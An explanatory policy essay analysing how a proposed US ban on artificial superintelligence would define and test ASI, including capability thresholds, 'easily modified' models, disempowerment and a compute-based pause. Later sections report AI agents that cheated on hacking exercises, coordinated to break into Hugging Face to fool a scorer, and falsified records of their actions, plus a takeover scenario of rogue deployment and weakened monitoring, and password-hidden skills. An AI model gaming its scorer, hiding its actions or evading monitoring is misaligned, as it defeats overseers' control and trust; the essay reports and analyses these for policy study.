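Even within one domain, showing that a system "exceeds" humans requires statistics. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* divides the system's average lead over the experts by the standard error, a measure of how much that lead could vary by chance, and suggests counting a domain only if the result is at least 2. The share of domains that pass is the system's coverage. Suppose a system averages 72 points and the experts 70, and the difference between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20. On a test of 100 tasks, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2, so the result is 1 and the domain does not count. With the same scores on 1,600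 tasks, the standard error is 0.5, the result is 4, and the domain counts, so whether a system is legal could depend on the length of the test.

Some experts doubt that any measurement could show whether a model is AGI. After OpenAI announced the arrival of an "AGI era" in September 2026, one told the Australian Computer Society, in its *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, that there was "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" for judging this. The bill's first test has the same weakness, but its result would decide whether somebody had committed a crime.

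### Speed, cost and physical work

Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as one of their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This choice could greatly affect which systems the bill covers. A system might draft contracts exactly as well as the median lawyer, but in ten seconds instead of a day. It would only match the lawyer on quality, but would far exceed the lawyer if "performance" includes speed. In that case, the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" would exclude very few systems.

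Counting cost could help a developer keep an expensive system outside the definition. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* compares systems with experts under the same price caps, and a system that needed $50,000 of computing to answer a routine legal question would do badly in that comparison. It would do better as computing became cheaper, so a model could become illegal without being changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes to finish a level of a puzzle game with a human baseline, which has the advantage of not depending on prices. Judging only the quality of the finished work would be simpler than either method, and neither wording of the first test mentions speed or cost.

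The word "cognitive" probably excludes physical work. Morris and colleagues use it to mean non-physical, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch. Under that reading, a system with no body could qualify as ASI. Burnell and colleagues, however, include motor control, such as controlling a robot arm, in one of their ten faculties. Many jobs combine cognitive and physical work wherever the line is drawn. A surgeon has to decide where to cut and then make the cut, so a regulator would have to choose whether to test only the decision.

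### What counts as one system

The first test in the announced definition covers "an artificial intelligence system", which could be a bare model or a product that adds web search, a calculator and other software. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product, since companies often keep its inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

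Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They list web search among several "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, here an unreliable memory. A model that looks up every historical date might get full marks from one evaluator and poor marks from the other. For a law meant to prevent harm, testing the whole product makes more sense, because the danger depends on what the product can do, wherever the ability comes from.

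A broad product can also consist entirely of narrow parts. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that a large enough collection of specialized AI experts would be generally intelligent, because human expertise also consists of recognizing patterns in particular fields. Suppose a company puts 200 specialized programs behind one chat window, which passes each question to the right program. The company may have built ASI from lawful components if the whole product counts as one system, but not if each program counts separately, because none comes close to meeting the definition alone. The second reading would encourage companies to split up their products, although the penalties described in the summary also apply to attempts to "circumvent" the ban.

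Teams of agents raise the same question on a larger scale, and they also affect what the system should be compared with. If a thousand cooperating agents count as one system, an accounting firm would be a fairer match than one accountant.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator tests a model in ten fields of work and gets the results below. The numbers are invented. A percentile of 70 means the model did better than 70% of the group.

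| Field | Percentile among all adults | Percentile among professionals in the field | Better than the best human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 99 | 97 | No |
| Software engineering | 99 | 90 | No |
| Medicine | 99 | 75 | No |
| Law | 99 | 70 | No |
| Accounting | 97 | 50 | No |
| Teaching | 80 | 35 | No |
| Negotiation | 65 | 20 | No |
| Project management | 30 | 5 | No |
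| Visual inspection | 20 | 5 | No |

The 50th percentile is the median, so the model matches the median accountant exactly. We assume that "most" means more than half and that the regulator considers six of these fields a broad range.

| Comparator | Announced wording: matches or exceeds in | Verdict | Introduced wording: exceeds in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 8 of 10 | ASI | 8 of 10 | ASI |
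| Median professional | 6 of 10 | ASI | 5 of 10 | Not ASI |
| Best human | 1 of 10 | Not ASI | 1 of 10 | Not ASI |

The sponsors changed the wording between 3 and 23 September. The change affects the result for this model only when the comparator is the median professional, and that difference depends on a tie in accounting.

The result in the middle row could also easily change. If the regulator splits software engineering into writing programs and securing them, and the model beats the median professional at both, it exceeds professionals in 6 of 11 fields and counts as ASI under the introduced wording. If speed counts, the tie in accounting becomes a win, and the model qualifies with 6 of 10. Averaging would also make it ASI, because its mean percentile among professionals is 54.7, above the median. Its results in translation and mathematics make up for its failures in project management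 and visual inspection. "In most domains" suggests counting fields one by one, but the announced phrase "across a broad range" could also describe an average.

### Narrow and uneven systems

The first test clearly excludes narrow systems. Stockfish plays chess better than any human, and Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. Neither covers a broad range of domains, let alone most of them, so both are lawful under either wording of the first test, whichever humans the regulator compares them with.

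Systems with uneven abilities are harder to classify. A model might beat experts in seven fields out of ten but, in the other three, fail at tasks a child could do. It would still be ASI under both wordings, even by the standard of experts, because seven is more than half and surely a broad range, and neither wording sets a minimum for the remaining fields.

The bill would ban this model as superintelligent, but two research measures would place it below human level. If the ten fields were the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure, and the model got full marks in seven and zero in the other three, it would score 70%, well short of AGI. On Fourati's measure it would score about 21%, slightly less than GPT-5.

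Whether that is a mistake depends on what the three failures are. A model that cannot read a clock, sing in tune or recognize a face could still be dangerous, and it would be foolish for a ban to ignore it for those reasons. But a model that cannot learn from experience, carry out a plan that takes more than a few days, or tell when it is wrong might be a superb adviser and yet achieve very little alone. Todd lists similar weaknesses among the reasons the models of early 2026 were not AGI. The first test treats both models alike because it gives every domain the same weight. Morris and colleagues raised the possibility of making some tasks compulsory, such as learning new skills, and a redrafted bill could include such a requirement.

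## Systems that can easily be modified to pass the test

Under the announced definition, a system that does not yet meet the first test still counts as ASI if it "can easily be modified to exhibit" the required capabilities. Sanders and Casar do not say in their summary who would do the modifying or how much effort counts as easy.

The September press accounts of the introduced bill omit the phrase, and so does Reason, which quotes other parts of the bill word for word. The sponsors may still have kept the phrase.

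If the sponsors did drop the phrase, the first test applies only to a system as it stands. A company could keep a model that was one week of training short of the threshold, and it wouldn't count as ASI until the company did that training. With the phrase, the model would probably count as ASI already.

The wording is older than either Senate bill. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models that exhibit, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security. It covered these models even if their developers had added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities. Biden's order didn't define "easily" either, but the word had little practical effect because companies' reporting duties initially depended on a training-compute threshold.

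### How abilities grow after training

People can often make a trained model more capable without changing its weights. They can give it tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code, or put it inside agent software, which feeds the results of each step back to the model and keeps notes on long tasks. Letting the model reason for longer before it answers often helps too, as does having it try a problem many times and picking the best attempt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a much smaller set of examples.

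Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). To compare them, they used published results to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods matched the estimated gain from increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase, though the gains varied a lot between tasks. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

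A later experiment shows how little fine-tuning can be enough to improve a model substantially. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released openly. They trained it on 1,000 questions, chosen from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, each with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American high-school students rose from 8 to 15 out of 30. It reached 17 when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

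At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that fine-tuning would cost about $21. The chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time. Alibaba's original training run took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. The fine-tuning therefore used less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute.

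Thirty problems is a small test, and the 1,000 examples came from a stronger model that somebody had to build first. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues improved a hacking agent without help from a stronger model. They limited themselves to eight H100-hours of computing and used methods an attacker might use, such as repeated attempts, better prompts and training on the agent's own successes. The agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to its starting rate.

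Both experiments mainly improved one kind of skill, whereas the first test requires skill in many domains. Fine-tuning a model on mathematics might add one domain to its total, which matters only if the model is already close to the threshold. Better agent software or longer reasoning could improve many domains at once, so a regulator should probably worry more about these modifications.

A regulator also has to find out what a model can already do. Researchers call this elicitation, and it uses many of the same methods. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tested it in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to recover the skill without the password. Prompting recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models they had made hardest to unlock.

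The modification phrase covers a model that never shows a skill but would after a little fine-tuning. Without the phrase, a developer could argue that the model does not "exhibit" the skill, and would have a reason not to test thoroughly for such skills.

### What "easily" could mean

Ease depends most obviously on money, but also on time and skill. Muennighoff and colleagues needed less than half an hour of training, but choosing the right 1,000 examples took expertise that few people have. A change that is easy for OpenAI's engineers may be impossible for a hospital that uses their model. The phrase also doesn't require a human to make the change, so it could cover a model that can improve itself. The introduced bill separately treats that ability as a warning sign.

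It is also unclear what counts as modifying a system. Giving a model more time to reason seems to count as using it, so the system would already exhibit whatever it can do with that time. Adding a search engine modifies a product but not the model inside it. These distinctions rarely matter under the announced wording, because if the change is easy, the system is covered either way. They would matter a great deal if the definition in the introduced bill doesn't mention modification.

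Suppose a company spends $400 million training a model, and a regulator compares the model with the median professional in ten fields. As in the earlier example, six fields count as a broad range. The figures are invented, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Changes to the model | Total added cost | Fields in which it matches or exceeds professionals |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4 of 10 |
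| Search, code tools and agent software | $20,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Fine-tuning on expert examples | $300,000 | 6 of 10 |
| Large-scale further training | $30 million | 8 of 10 |

If "easily" means for $100,000 or less, the model can reach only five fields and is lawful. If the limit is $1 million, it can reach six and is ASI, even if nobody ever makes the changes. The limit would also need updating as costs fall. If the cost of the fine-tuned version halved every year, it would be $75,000 after two years, and the model would be ASI under the $100,000 limit too.

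A regulator could instead set the limit as a share of the original training cost. At 1%, the limit for this model is $4 million, so it is ASI. But if a more efficient company had trained an identical model for $20 million, the limit would be $200,000 and the model would be lawful. A fixed budget would treat the two models alike, which better suits a law about what systems can do.

### The comparison with firearms law

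American firearms law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive, and the National Firearms Act's definition of a machine gun includes a weapon that "can be readily restored" to automatic fire. Neither law sets a numerical limit for "readily", so courts have decided case by case. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a gun was readily restorable even though the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. In *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980), a trial court held that guns were not readily restorable when the work required a master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment.

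In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) drew on such cases to define "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy". Its rule lists eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, the extent of the changes, and whether the process would ruin the item. Most of these apply fairly well to AI. Fine-tuning Qwen would count as quick and cheap on rented equipment, and the "parts" are available because Muennighoff and colleagues published their 1,000 examples. The expertise required would count against saying that the model can be "readily" modified.

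The ATF rule also covered kits of parts that buyers assemble into guns, often without serial numbers. Gun owners, manufacturers and others sued, arguing that the Gun Control Act did not extend to such kits or to unfinished frames and receivers, the core parts of a gun. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), holding that the Act covers at least some kits and some unfinished frames and receivers. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion described a kit that a first-time builder had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Because the plaintiffs had challenged the rule as a whole, the justices didn't have to decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside it.

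The case gives the sponsors some support. A law can regulate an unfinished item because little work remains to finish it, and an agency can spell out what counts as little. But the dispute was about whether the agency's rule fit the statute it was issued under, so the decision does not settle whether "easily" is too vague for a criminal ban.

Part of the decision might also help the government if the introduced bill has no phrase about modification. The Gun Control Act's clause on frames and receivers doesn't include the words "readily be converted", and the lower court had concluded partly from this that the clause excludes unfinished frames and receivers. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that people often use the name of a manufactured object for an unfinished version whose purpose is clear. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a nearly finished superintelligence is already a superintelligence.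 This argument would be more convincing against a company that had announced it was building one than against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to proof. Everyone knows what a finished pistol is, and an ATF examiner can assemble a kit and fire it. But nobody can be sure what modifying a model will achieve until someone tries it. If a regulator's team spends $1 million and fails to turn a model into ASI, another team might still succeed with the same budget and a better idea. A successful test would also be a problem, because the regulator would have had to build a superintelligence to show that the model could easily be turned into one.

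### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and change them. The original developer cannot recall the copies. If one of these models turned out to be ASI, the new department could order its destruction, but it would have no practical way to find every copy.

Under the announced wording, a model that someone could easily turn into ASI would already be ASI, so its developer would have broken the law by building it, whether or not anyone modified it. This would apply even if the weights stayed secret, because the developer itself could make the change. Publishing the weights would still increase the danger, because far more people could try to modify the model and could remove its safeguards. It could also help prove the violation, because an outsider who succeeded with few resources would have shown that the modification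 was easy.

If the phrase is gone, the stranger would be the one who developed ASI, and a prosecutor would need another basis for charging the original developer. The sponsors' summary mentions penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the ban, which could apply to a company that published a nearly finished system with instructions for the last step. Reason also reports that the introduced bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that knew a week of fine-tuning would probably produce ASI, and published the weights anyway, might well meet that standard.

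A developer could defend itself by testing, before release, whether its system can easily be modified to pass. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI imitated a malicious user by fine-tuning its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model still did worse than o3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. A similar test for ASI would be good evidence that a company had not been reckless, although it could only cover the modification methods known at the time.

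Other lawmakers have used training compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. Under California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, the original developer of a very large model would have remained responsible for fine-tuned versions unless someone else fine-tuned it using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI generally treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The $21 fine-tuning of Qwen would fall far below both thresholds.

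A rule like California's would be harsh in a law with 20-year prison terms, because a developer could go to prison over a method that a stranger invented after the release. Making only the stranger responsible would be fairer to the developer but would do little to prevent ASI, since the stranger might be anonymous or live abroad. Sanders and Casar could reduce both problems by defining "easily" as what a skilled team can achieve within a fixed budget using methods known at release, and by requiring developers to test for this before publishing any weights.

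## The second test: the ability to disempower humanity

The second test covers AI systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity or, in the bill as introduced, its destruction. Sanders and Casar do not define any of these words in their summary, and "disempowerment" is the hardest to define precisely.

### What disempowerment means

Researchers who write about AI risk usually use "disempowerment" to mean that people permanently lose the power to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the word this way. It considers AI systems that gain power in unintended ways until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. People in such a world might be healthy and well fed, but they could not vote the AI out or switch it off.

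AI systems could disempower humanity suddenly, by seizing weapons and communications within a few days. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which no AI system seizes anything. They argue that governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it cannot ignore them for long. If AI did people's work more cheaply, governments would have less reason to heed votes and protests, and companies would have less reason to cater to people who no longer earned wages. Each step could be legal and profitable, and any company or country that held back would fall behind its competitors.

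The second test would not cover this process, because nobody plans it. A million AI systems that each did one job well, such as approving loans or writing news, might together leave people with no influence, although none of them could "plan and execute" that result. The first test might cover some of the more general systems. A system that replaces people in most cognitive work probably equals them at it, which is enough under the announced wording. But the introduced wording requires a system to exceed human performance, and one that companies prefer only because it is cheaper may not do so.

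A slow takeover would count if a system could plan it. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, outlines how one might happen. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and helped investigate the July break-in. In her scenario, agents first set up a "rogue deployment", meaning that they run secretly on an AI company's own computers. They recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work to these models, including the development of their successors, and governments and armed forces come to depend on them too. The agents could then seize power by force. To outsiders, most of this would look like the ordinary adoption of AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a prosecutor could point to the agents' plan.

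Several of the dangers the sponsors mention fall short of both "disempowerment" and "destruction". Sen. Bernie Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, Roll Call reported, and his office's press release warns of AI-developed bioweapons that might kill tens of millions. A system that could kill fifty million people but do nothing worse would probably not meet the second test, because more than 99% of humanity would still be alive and in charge. The introduced bill covers this danger separately, by treating help with designing biological weapons as a precursor characteristic.

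### Overthrowing or undermining the US government

The last clause of the announced wording, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", sets a much lower bar. "Overthrow" has a long history in American law. Seditious conspiracy, for example, includes conspiring to overthrow the government by force. "Undermine" is much broader. Americans routinely accuse leakers, foreign hackers and the opposing party of undermining the government.

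In 2020, Russian intelligence officers got into the networks of nine federal agencies through a tampered update to SolarWinds software. Most people would say that this undermined the US government, but the government kept working and humanity lost no power. If undermining a government is enough, an AI system that could plan and carry out a similar operation would be ASI. A system that could run thousands of fake social media accounts to make voters distrust an election result would arguably be ASI too.

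A defendant could reply that "including by" introduces a means of disempowering humanity, so undermining the government counts only if it disempowers humanity. This is a good argument, especially since courts tend to resolve serious ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favor. But a developer deciding whether to train a model would not want to rely on it, because they could face 20 years in prison if a court disagreed.

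The press release uses the phrase "the capacity to overthrow human governments", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quoted. This wording leaves out undermining but is not limited to the United States. Taken literally, it would count any system able to overthrow the government of Tuvalu, a country of about 10,000 people, as superintelligent.

It is unclear from the press accounts whether the introduced bill still has the clause about the US government. If Sanders and Casar removed it, they greatly narrowed the test, because a system that could weaken or topple one government would no longer qualify for that reason alone.

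### Sufficient capabilities

The summary doesn't say how likely a system must be to succeed for its capabilities to count as "sufficient". A court would probably take the word to mean enough to succeed, or at least to succeed more often than not. That reading would exclude a system that experts agreed had a 1% chance of destroying humanity if it tried. Many people would want to ban such a system, because a 1% risk to eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

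A system's chance of success also depends on the opposition it faces. A hacking system that could have taken over most of the world's networks in 2020 might fail against the defenses of 2030, which other AI systems may be running. The same system could therefore be ASI one year and lawful a few years later. A lawful system could also come to count as ASI, because the more that governments and companies leave to AI, the less a system would have to do to take control.

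A system must be able to both "plan and execute", so a chatbot that could write a workable plan for a takeover but not carry it out would fail the test. A computer that launched a country's nuclear missiles whenever its sensors detected an attack would also fail, because it couldn't plan anything, even though it could come close to destroying humanity.

The second test does not require that an AI system be able to operate outside human control. Sanders included that condition in a post that Axios quoted, which described superintelligence as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Under the second test, if a general ordered a system to overthrow the government, and it could plan and carry out the overthrow, it would qualify even though the idea was the general's. It probably would not qualify if the general had to do an essential part himself, such as persuading other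 officers to join.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Nearly everyone would lose power, but some humans would still be in charge, so a developer could argue that "humanity" had not been disempowered. The announced clause about overthrowing the US government weakens that defense, which is a good reason to keep the clause, though without the word "undermining".

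Whether a model meets this test may depend on how many copies of it are running. A million copies working together might overpower a government, even if one copy is no more dangerous than a clever criminal. The summary refers to "AI systems" in the plural, which gives a regulator some basis for counting the copies together. This makes sense, since anyone with enough chips can run more copies. But the same model could then be ASI in OpenAI's data centers and lawful on a university's few machines.

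A regulator could consider only the access to weapons and infrastructure that a system has now, or also the access it could get. Under the first approach, an extremely capable system in a sealed laboratory would be lawful, because it couldn't reach anything outside. That would defeat the purpose of banning development as well as deployment. The second approach would cover the sealed system if it could probably talk or hack its way out. It could also cover a less capable system that an army was about to connect to weapons. The second approach fits the bill's purpose better, but it requires much more guesswork.

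### Ability and intent

The second test concerns what a system could do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A system could meet it even if it had always obeyed its operators and done only medical research.

One reason to apply this test even to careful developers is that a model's obedience gives little protection if the wrong person gives the orders. A thief who stole the model's weights could also fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Developers also have no reliable way to confirm that a model which behaves well in tests will do so when it has a real chance to take power. The law already treats some objects this way, such as nuclear bombs, which private citizens may not keep even if their intentions are peaceful.

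The drawback is that the bill rules out most of the ways a developer might show that a powerful system is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Only the first kind would clearly be a defense under the second test. The argument from strong controls might help if the system really couldn't get past them.

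In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill as announced, though he supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. He prefers a rule that leaves the other arguments open. He recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which developers could build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority "with high assurance" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus thinks this would give companies an incentive to meet a high standard. It would also put the burden of proof on the developer, which is very important because the ability to disempower humanity is so hard to test.

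### How anyone could test for it

To judge whether a system could disempower humanity, evaluators have to measure abilities that a takeover would probably require, such as working alone for a long time, hacking and persuading people. They cannot let the system attempt a takeover to find out.

METR measures autonomy by giving models software tasks and recording how long each task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it found that the best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 projected that agents might be able to complete projects lasting weeks without supervision by the end of the year, according to *Can AI Go Rogue?*, BestHub's summary of the report. The report also estimated that human experts would need months to plan and carry out thorough sabotage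 of a large company. It found no evidence that agents were funding themselves or pursuing power over the long term. Disempowering humanity would presumably take far more work than sabotaging one company.

Hacking tests often require the model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion by having nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models and measuring how far their opinions moved. Such experiments are useful for judging the risk to elections, but shifting somebody's opinion of a tax is much easier than persuading a general to join a coup.

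AI companies use results like these to decide whether a model has crossed the thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which abilities call for stronger safeguards. A model crosses the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. This is quite close to "plan and execute". But the framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could cross the threshold and still be far from able to disempower humanity.

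Staying below every threshold is better evidence, because a system that cannot carry out a severe cyberattack is unlikely to be able to take over by hacking. But the strength of that evidence depends on which abilities the thresholds cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks in that same revision, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

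Combining the separate results is harder still. If a takeover needed five steps, and a system had an 80% chance of completing each, it would complete all five only about 33% of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about 98%, but people would probably notice the first failure and shut the system down, unless it could hide what it had done.

Companies can act on weaker evidence than a court can. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for its ability to help with weapons, such as biological weapons. A court could not convict anybody because a model *might* be able to disempower humanity. By the time the evidence was strong enough to convict, it could be too late for the law to do much good.

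Marcus calls the bill "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and fears that it would let authoritarians manipulate the rules. Because testing is difficult, an administration could pick the most alarming estimate of what a model might do when it disliked the company, and a more reassuring one when it favored the company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Marcus also objects that the bill focuses on hypothetical future risks, such as AI that plans to disempower humanity, at the expense of current ones. The sponsors' best answer is the break-in of July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account of it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company,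 and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises like those described above, and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents doing the same and set up a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

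According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a general way to produce the answers to their exercises within four hours, although early reports said they were trying to get those answers. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, so most of those who joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked and then fool it. Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that it had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

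The break-in does show some of the abilities a takeover would need. Agents divided up projects that outlasted any single agent's run, and together they did things none could have done alone. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to notice. This is a strong reason to count cooperating agents together.

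Cotra considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. In late August she expected that within another six months the best agents would be able to set up a rogue deployment, the first step in her scenario. But the second test is about ability, and the progress she describes is mostly in what agents are inclined to do: how many take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious they are and how much they deceive. A reader of her essay listed ways an AI might take over, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and a sudden robot coup, and thought most would be out of reach in those six months.

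What the agents did also fell far short of disempowering humanity. They broke into one company, using computers that another company was paying for, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. They also spent days on a check that did not exist, which was poor strategy. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since their target was the scorer. An internal OpenAI model produced most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 5%, so the incident is weaker evidence about the models the public was using.

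The agents were not trying to take over anything, so none of this shows the most they could have done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether an agent would have been willing to do worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not determine this in six days. They had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems by the agents under investigation.

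## Advanced AI systems and precursor characteristics

The introduced bill also has rules for two kinds of AI that fall short of superintelligence. It identifies "advanced" systems by training compute and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" by what they can do. A model can belong to either category without belonging to the other.

### What the pause would stop

Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Sanders and Casar had already proposed "pausing advanced AI development" in their 3 September summary, but they did not give a compute threshold.

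Press accounts all describe a pause on development, so a company couldn't start training a new model above the bill's threshold. It probably couldn't train an existing advanced model further either, because developers make many new versions that way. But under this reading, a company also couldn't retrain a model to fix a security flaw, unless the bill has an exception for safety work.

It is less clear whether a company could release a model it had finished before the pause. The ban on superintelligence covers both development and deployment, while the accounts of the pause mention only development. According to Cappelletti, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the new rules were in place. If nothing restricts deployment until then, companies could release finished models without review during the pause but would need approval afterwards, which would give them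 a reason to release those models before the pause ended.

Existing services would probably keep running, since none of the accounts mentions switching anything off.

| Activity | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with 10^25 or more operations | Not allowed | Allowed with a charter, after submitting a plan |
| Training an existing advanced model further | Probably not allowed | Probably the same as for a new model |
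| Releasing a finished advanced model | Unclear | Allowed with federal approval |
| Continuing to offer an existing advanced model | Probably allowed | The seller needs a charter; whether the model needs approval is unclear |
| Training a model with fewer than 10^25 operations | Allowed, unless another part of the bill forbids it | The same |

### How the pause would end

According to Stan, the pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and clear rules were in place. None of the press accounts mentions a deadline for meeting these two conditions. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start its testing program, which would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

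A new department could take years to meet both conditions. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies joined it the following March, but they already had staff. The AI department would have to hire most of its experts, often in competition with AI companies that pay far more. Agencies also commonly need more than a year to write a major rule because they have to publish a draft and consider public comments.

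"Fully staffed" is an odd condition, since large federal departments always have vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by keeping the department small and publishing a few short rules.

After the pause, developers would need a charter, and Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before "public deployment". Casar defended these requirements by saying that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". American drug companies, for example, need the government's permission to test a new drug on people and again to sell it.

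The word "public" may leave a gap, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to submit a plan for that model but might not have needed approval to run it.

### How to estimate training compute

For a standard language model, training compute is approximately

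*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The total training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the model would not count as advanced, although users would hardly notice the difference.

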